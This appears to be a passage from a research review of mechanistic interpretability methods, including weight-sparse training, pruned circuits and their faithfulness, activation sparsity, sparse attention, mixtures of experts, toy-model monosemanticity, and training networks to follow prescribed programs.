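*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified indirect-object task, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, which avoids the built-in advantage that counting edges gives sparse models. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

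The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found that they could do something different from the full model. In one test, Drori changed the correct answers in the first pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the new answers more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task.

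Pruning can do this because switching off a node changes the input to later nodes, so a search over thousands of nodes can find combinations whose side effects happen to produce the desired answer. The final layer normalization makes this easier. Switching off most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream vector, and the normalization scales up whatever remains. A few nodes that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model can therefore determine it in the pruned one. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

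Some nodes also changed meaning. One had negative activations on female names in the pruned model but positive activations on male names in the full model. In another circuit, a head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned circuit still worked because the head's value dimensions were active almost only on names.

The clearest failure came from the simplified indirect-object task, where the model should continue a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the gender of the second. The second rule fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so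 it can't have relied mainly on that rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender.

Fixing the scaling factors made the circuits generalize better in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, so layer normalization isn't the whole problem. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unneeded nodes instead of removing all of them at once, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do with the pieces of a model's weights.

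These failures don't necessarily apply to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori set inactive nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. But using averages doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit either, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

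Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on pruning, so researchers would need to measure it again with a more faithful method.

Comparisons between circuits can be just as sensitive to method. When Sheng and Fu compared circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one, the groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than random groups would. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

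### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to test a sparse model is to remove a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this with samples of the nonzero weights in MLP layers. They set weights to zero one at a time and found the positions in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to describe those positions. One successful program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

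To score a description $f$, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except at the positions that $f$ picks out. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight active only where $f$ applies. The share of the weight's effect that the description recovers is

$$r(f) = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

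A good description recovers most of the effect when the weight is kept active only where the description applies, and little when the weight is kept active only everywhere else. The score is therefore the smaller of $r(f)$ and $1 - r(\text{not } f)$. To pass, a description needed a score of at least 0.75 and could apply to no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a description that applied almost everywhere could pass without explaining anything.

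The researchers then tested the best description of each weight on new text, first on one sample and then on ten more.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

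Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to describe, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed on all ten samples taken together. Dense models have few high-impact weights, perhaps because they spread each function over many connections. The sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

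This is better evidence for sparse training than the size of pruned circuits. The test keeps the rest of the model working normally, so it can't create a new circuit by removing thousands of nodes. It also covers ordinary text instead of one narrow task, and it gives more detail than looking at neurons. One neuron in the code model seemed to just detect numbers, but its nine input weights had separate descriptions, including ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

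Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from the best model failed the strict test. Some may have clear roles that the programs couldn't express, since the programs used only nearby tokens, not meaning. The descriptions also cover when a weight matters but not what it does. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing that language model moved the results by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

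### Limiting the activations

Sparse weights limit how many connections a neuron has. Researchers had earlier tried to make neurons easier to interpret by limiting how many are active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual non-linear function in MLP layers with one called SoLU. The formula, given in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, is

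$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The function multiplies each activation by its softmax, which is close to 1 for an activation much larger than the rest and close to 0 for the others. Take a layer with four neurons. If a feature activates one of them with a strength of 4, the function returns about 3.8 for that neuron. If the feature instead activates all four with a strength of 2, the input vector has the same length, but the function returns only 0.5 for each neuron. The output vector then has a length of 1. This favors giving each feature its own neuron.

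People who inspected the neurons could make sense of roughly 40% to 60% of them, depending on the model's size, compared with 30% to 40% in ordinary models. Changing the activation function alone made the models less capable, but adding layer normalization after it restored their performance. *Softmax Linear Units* reports "little to no cost" to performance in its abstract, but also warns that the models may have made some features clearer by hiding others. Layer normalization can scale up small activations, so features spread thinly over many neurons can still reach later layers. Some of the gain in interpretability may therefore have come from moving superposition somewhere harder to see.

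A more recent method removes the small activations completely. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories and kept only the $K$ largest activations in each MLP layer (eight of 8,192 in the main model). A language model described what activates a neuron and used its description to predict whether new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

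The sparse model needed MLP layers eight times as wide as the dense model's to reach the same loss, so its neurons were clearer at equal loss but not at equal size. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that the loss followed

$$L \approx 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP layers divided by that of the residual stream. By this formula, keeping eight activations instead of 64 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The extra width also takes compute, since the model has to calculate all the activations before it can pick the largest.

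The researchers also found small circuits for individual predictions in this model, with a median of 12 neurons. But they searched for neurons that preserved a prediction when all the others were set to zero, so Drori's objections apply to these circuits too, though not to the test of individual neurons.

### Making attention sparse after training

Researchers can also start with a finished model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further so that their heads attended to far fewer tokens. Each head has a gate for every pair of positions, and the probability that the gate is open depends on the query and key. An open gate leaves the attention weight unchanged, and a closed one sets it to zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates as long as the loss stays below a chosen limit. If the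 loss rises above the limit, the pressure to close gates automatically weakens.

| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Attention links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their loss limits, so the sparse and dense versions have nearly equal loss at equal size. A loss increase of 0.04 raises OLMo's perplexity by about 4%. The additional training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single H100, which is far less than the extra compute needed to train with sparse weights from the start. In a preliminary test, a sparse version of another model did about as well as a dense one at finding information in long texts.

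Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying task took 61 heads in the original model but only nine in the sparse one, and these nine had cleaner induction patterns. Across all tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links than the original ones.

These circuits can't simply be substituted for those of the original model, because on two tasks only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the additional training. The method also limits where a head attends, but not how many functions it has or what it writes. A head that handles years in one text and line breaks in another could fully satisfy the constraint. Draye and colleagues measured circuit size and did not count each head's functions.

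### Mixtures of monosemantic experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces each MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more neurons than a dense model without using them all on every token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a version designed to make the neurons more monosemantic. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to zero, and it sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

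The researchers trained several models on records of chess games, because the positions of the pieces provide known features to look for. All the models used the same number of parameters per token. *Coverage* measures how well individual neurons indicate facts about the board, and *reconstruction* measures how well one can recover the board from the neurons.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
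|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar to GPT-2 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, designed for monosemantic experts | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X had clearer neurons than the dense model and a slightly lower loss with the same number of active parameters, though it had more parameters in total. Most of the gain in coverage came from using experts at all, since the ordinary mixture of experts did almost as well, and MoE-X's special design mainly improved reconstruction. SoLU and the better of two versions of Monet scored lower than the ordinary dense model on both measures, although both were designed to be more interpretable. Yang and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, and the neurons may clearly represent other features that the chess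 facts don't cover.

On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 small and 18.36 for an ordinary mixture of experts. MoE-X used about 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 small has 124 million, so the two weren't compared at equal compute. The ordinary mixture is a fairer comparison, and the more interpretable MoE-X did worse than it at the small size but better at the medium size, where the perplexities were 14.78 for MoE-X and 15.43 for the ordinary mixture. These results don't show that the interpretable design consistently helps or hurts perplexity.

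Ordinary mixtures of experts may already be somewhat easier to interpret than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that their experts are less polysemantic than dense MLP layers, and that many specialize in narrow linguistic or semantic operations. Developers already use mixtures of experts because they need less compute for the same performance, so they don't have to give up anything more to get this improvement. But it applies only to MLP layers, and attention heads can still combine unrelated functions.

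## Choosing a cleaner circuit among equally capable ones

Sparse training makes circuits cleaner by restricting what a model can learn, and the model usually needs more width or compute to make up for it. That cost might be avoidable. If ordinary training can end in several equally good solutions, and some of them have cleaner circuits than others, researchers would only have to choose a clean one. This argument has four premises:

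1. Several solutions to the same training problem reach the same loss.
2. Some of these solutions have cleaner circuits than others.
3. Researchers can measure which ones are cleaner.
4. Researchers can steer training toward the cleaner ones.

Equally capable circuits don't always include one that is clearly cleaner. In modular addition, clock-like and pizza-like networks both add almost perfectly, and neither method is obviously cleaner than the other.

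### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Their main task has 512 features. Each is active on one input in 64, with a strength between 0 and 1, so about eight are active at a time. A fixed random matrix $P$ compresses the feature vector $f$ into 64 dimensions, and a network with one layer of neurons has to recover all 512 values:

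$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 P f + b), \qquad y = W_2 h.$$

Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could measure directly how many of them each neuron responds to. If $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is active, at full strength, the neuron's score is

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)}.$$

Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999. A neuron that responds to one feature with 0.9 and to another with 0.1 scores 0.9, so it would not count.

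They first trained networks with 1,024 neurons at different learning rates, and the losses were practically identical. At low learning rates, the networks had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

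The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably filter out weak interference. The researchers therefore started the biases at about −1 instead of about zero. At that value no neuron is active and training can't begin, so they applied weight decay, which slowly moved the biases toward zero until some neurons became active. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

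The effect on loss depended on the number of neurons. With more than 512, the networks that started with negative biases had a slightly lower loss than those that started near zero. With 256 to 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher, and with 128 or fewer there was no visible difference. Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons but needed more compute. The researchers tried to save compute by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary networks did better for the same compute.

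Accidental overlap explains the main result better than scarcity does. A network with 1,024 neurons has enough for each of the 512 features to have its own, and changing only the starting biases removed most of the sharing without raising the loss. Every network had the same shortage of input dimensions, 64 for 512 features, so that shortage can't explain why some were cleaner. Between 256 and 512 neurons, where neurons were scarce, cleaner networks did slightly worse, as one would expect if some of the sharing was useful.

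These polysemantic neurons respond to most features at once, so they seem to arise from a somewhat different accident than the one behind the collision count, where two features happen to start out strongest in the same neuron. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what algorithm the most polysemantic networks use. They tentatively suggest that no path of equal loss connects the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions. If one did, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept changing after the loss leveled off. If they are right, researchers would have to steer training early, because further training would not turn one kind of solution into the other.

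Even the cleanest networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons slightly raise each output in proportion to how strong its feature appears. This improves the estimates, because a weak signal may come from a real feature. A score that only counted polysemantic neurons would penalize networks for this useful step.

Negative biases didn't always work. On a second task, which required absolute values, the cleaner networks had a lower loss, but producing them reliably also required a higher learning rate or slower decay. On the main task, almost no monosemantic neurons were left when about 128 features were active at a time, twice the number of input dimensions.

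In the experiments, when some features were much rarer than others, the networks seemed to keep learning the rare ones long after the loss had stopped visibly falling. So two models could have nearly the same loss even though one lacks a rare skill. Anyone choosing between models based on their circuits would have to compare the models' abilities as well as their loss.

### Tests in larger models

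By adding neurons, researchers can make a vision model's neurons cleaner without changing its output, but they have yet to show this in a language model. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits neurons in a trained vision model into subunits. It collects the inputs that activate a neuron most, groups them by which earlier neurons caused the activation, and gives each group its own subunit. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 3 and 1 from three earlier neurons, and the first drives it on dogs, the second on violins and the third on both. One subunit gets the weights 2, 0 and 0.5, and the other gets 0, 3 and 0.5. The two subunits always add up to the original neuron's value.

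The subunits were more monosemantic than the original neurons. But the next layer receives only their sum, so the network computes exactly what it did before. The method gives researchers a cleaner description and separate parts to adjust, but it doesn't change which solution training finds.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, did change the training. They arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and penalized differences between the weights of neighbors:

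$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

For each image class they tested, the researchers took the 16 units that responded most to it and inserted those units' activations into a run on an image of another class. They compared the effect on the output with the effect of doing the same with 16 random units. They also measured how selective individual neurons were, on a scale where 1 means a neuron responds to a single class.

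| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Effect relative to random units | Average selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 0.236 |

The weak penalty concentrated the effect in fewer units without reducing accuracy, but neither penalty strength made individual neurons more selective. Whether the circuits became cleaner therefore depends on the measure. Selectivity for whole classes may also be too coarse to detect neurons that specialize in textures or parts of objects.

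Some researchers think monosemantic neurons are a disadvantage. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) reports that deactivating a neuron for French raised the loss more in a small language model than in a larger one, and proposes that larger models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. In *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), Wang, Di and colleagues found that monosemanticity fell as Pythia models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then suppressed monosemantic neurons while pretraining models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and report that performance improved.

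Their score measures how far an activation $z$ is from the neuron's average, relative to its variance:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

This score is a poor measure of how many functions a neuron has. A neuron with an activation of 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest scores 99 whenever it is active, whether all of those inputs are French or half are French and half are about chess. Wang and colleagues checked that the score is high for neurons already known to be monosemantic, but that doesn't rule out high scores for polysemantic neurons that are rarely active.

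*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It found no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size. On three datasets, a penalty on correlated features also improved preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. But neurons can be uncorrelated even if each responds to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, calls the question unsettled. Both sides altered training and measured performance, each with a different stand-in for monosemanticity, and neither result shows whether equally capable models differ in how clean they are.

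### What a selection score would have to measure

Jermyn and colleagues could count each neuron's features because they knew all the features in advance. In a language model, researchers would have to find the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when it is retrained with a different seed. Broader groups of related features may be more stable. Researchers counting functions per component should therefore use these groups or average over several autoencoders.

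Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse story model to test how well these tools recover known units. Only eight neurons per layer are active at a time, so a layer's output is the sum of eight known vectors. For each neuron's vector in one layer, the researchers found the most similar direction a sparse autoencoder had learned. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.465. For a transcoder, which also uses the layer's input, it averaged 0.709. A count based on either tool would contain errors, and one based on the autoencoder would probably be worse.

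The same model could help researchers check a selection score. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A good score should clearly rate the sparse layer as cleaner than its dense imitation, although the two do nearly the same thing.

Ablation would show whether the components that a circuit leaves out are unnecessary. The answer shouldn't depend on how researchers remove them. A model also shouldn't score higher because it still works after losing any single head, since a model with many spare induction heads does too. The score should favor explanations that correctly predict the effect of each removal, including when several components are removed together.

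Comparisons between seeds are harder to use. The argument assumes that different runs can reach different solutions, so a clean circuit needn't look like the circuits from other seeds. And if all the runs agree, they may all have learned the same polysemantic solution. Repeated runs are more useful for testing whether a training method reliably gives cleaner circuits or did so once by luck. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers usually don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small exists in a copy trained with another seed. It also warns about selecting for clean neurons. Later work found that neurons that respond to a single image class, once considered a promising basis for interpretability, were a leftover from early training.

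Searching for a circuit also adds uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated the search after resampling the data, and the circuits changed, more so in larger models. This may be because several different circuits satisfy the same criteria. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the ablation method and prompt wording for one task in one model. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. So the searches find something real, but a small difference between two models could come from the search rather than the models.

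Choosing by circuit size alone would make this problem worse. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in their sparse models, but Drori showed that pruning can produce small circuits that the full model doesn't use. If researchers trained 100 models and kept the one with the smallest circuit, they might pick the model in which pruning was most misleading. They would need to reject circuits that fail on new kinds of input before comparing the sizes of the rest.

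### Training a network to follow a given program

Researchers can also decide on the algorithm in advance and train a network to follow it, rather than choosing among solutions. *Interchange intervention training* does this by swapping intermediate results between inputs. Suppose a program adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. Given 1, 2 and 3, it computes a + b = 3 and returns 6. Given 5, 1 and 7, it computes a + b = 6. If we use this second value of a + b in the first calculation, the program returns 6 + 3 = 9. The researchers assign a component of the network to a + b, make the same swap there, and train the network to return 9 as well.

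This allows the other components to influence the answer. *InterpBench* found that they often did, even when the assigned components behaved as the program required. It therefore introduced a strict version, which also swaps the activations of components outside the circuit and penalizes the network if its answer changes. The training loss then has separate terms for giving correct answers, following the program and ignoring the unused components.

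Besides its Tracr models, the collection contains a model that follows a simplified indirect-object circuit. The researchers trained the 16 models they studied most closely until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on validation data. So for these small tasks, a network could follow a prescribed circuit without losing accuracy. But the training doesn't always work. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and kept only the eight models that passed their check.

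The evidence that the imposed circuits are complete is weaker. Replacing a component's activations with averages or with activations from other inputs affected the answer only if the component was in the circuit. Replacing them with zeros also affected the answer for components outside the circuit. Zeros are an unreliable test, but the training also allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant that the rest of the network depends on. And because each model performs only one task, these experiments can't show how much imposing a circuit would impair other abilities.

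Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, took a step in that direction by training several circuits into one transformer. The tasks included checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters, and the first token of the input identified which task to perform. The circuits shared MLP layers but had separate attention heads. The strict training in *InterpBench* swaps one unused component at a time, so two unused components could act as backups for each other. To make such backups less likely, Anders and Garriga-Alonso swapped a random subset of the unused components at each step, half of them on average.

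They hoped the shared layers would develop polysemantic neurons, but ran out of time to check. They did not force the circuits to share neurons, so the network may have given each task its own neurons. Models like these would still be useful for testing a selection score. Researchers could train two models on the same tasks, one with shared layers and one with separate layers for each task, match their accuracy, and see whether the score distinguishes them.

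### Adding a program to a language model

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, imposed programs on a model that already had other abilities, GPT-2-large. They compiled three programs with Tracr, which add whole numbers, count the letter "x" and check whether each kind of bracket balances. They then trained GPT-2 on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(1 - \cos(Mx_i, c_i)\right).$$

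The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text. In the third, $x_i$ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer $i$, $c_i$ is the compiled model's stream, $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model, and $M$ is a learned matrix that translates between the two streams. This term is small when GPT-2's stream contains the program's variables. During training, after the last of these $k$ layers, the researchers also replaced the part of GPT-2's stream that didn't hold the variables with the same part from another example. The model could then get the right answer consistently only by using the part that did hold them.

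Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which kept the penalty on changed text predictions, the imposed program cost little accuracy except in addition.

| Task | Fine-tuning alone | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Addition | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Other abilities declined little. Perplexity on a Shakespeare text rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed at about 59%. Results on two classification tasks ranged from 3.4 points lower to 7.8 points higher. Each experiment used a single seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

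To test whether GPT-2 uses the imposed variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the directions that encode the program's answer in the bracket task. This lowered accuracy much more than the same amount of noise in random directions. The model therefore depends on these directions, but it could have computed the answer another way and stored it there. They didn't repeat the test for addition or counting.

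New kinds of input are a stronger test, because a model that runs the program should succeed wherever the program does. The compiled programs would solve all the following cases perfectly.

| New inputs | Fine-tuning alone | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket strings with only the last bracket missing | 75.3% | 96.6% |
| Sums that carry through every digit, such as 299 + 1 | 49.1% | 47.8% |
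| Counting when every letter is "x" | 33.3% | 21.9% |
| Counting with "z" in place of "y" | 3.0% | 4.6% |

GPT-2 clearly wasn't running the program in general on addition and counting, although its residual stream matched the program's variables during training. The bracket results are much better, but they don't prove GPT-2 was running the bracket program. The model also reached 99.1% on strings with a new kind of bracket, which the compiled program can't handle, so it had probably learned something broader.

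Vergara-Browne and Soto added new circuits to GPT-2 without trying to clean up its existing ones, and they didn't count the functions of its heads. Only toy models with known features support the complete argument that circuits can be made cleaner without making anything else worse. Imposed circuits have worked mainly in small models with one task. No one has shown that a general language model could have had cleaner circuits and the same abilities without some other drawback.

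A direct test could begin with many small language models that differ only in their seeds and starting biases. Researchers would keep the models that match in loss and on a wide range of tasks, including rare tasks, then count the functions that their neurons and attention heads perform on ordinary text. If some models were noticeably cleaner, researchers would then train more from the same starting conditions with new seeds. If the models hardly differed, there would be nothing to select, and researchers would have to change the architecture or the training objective.
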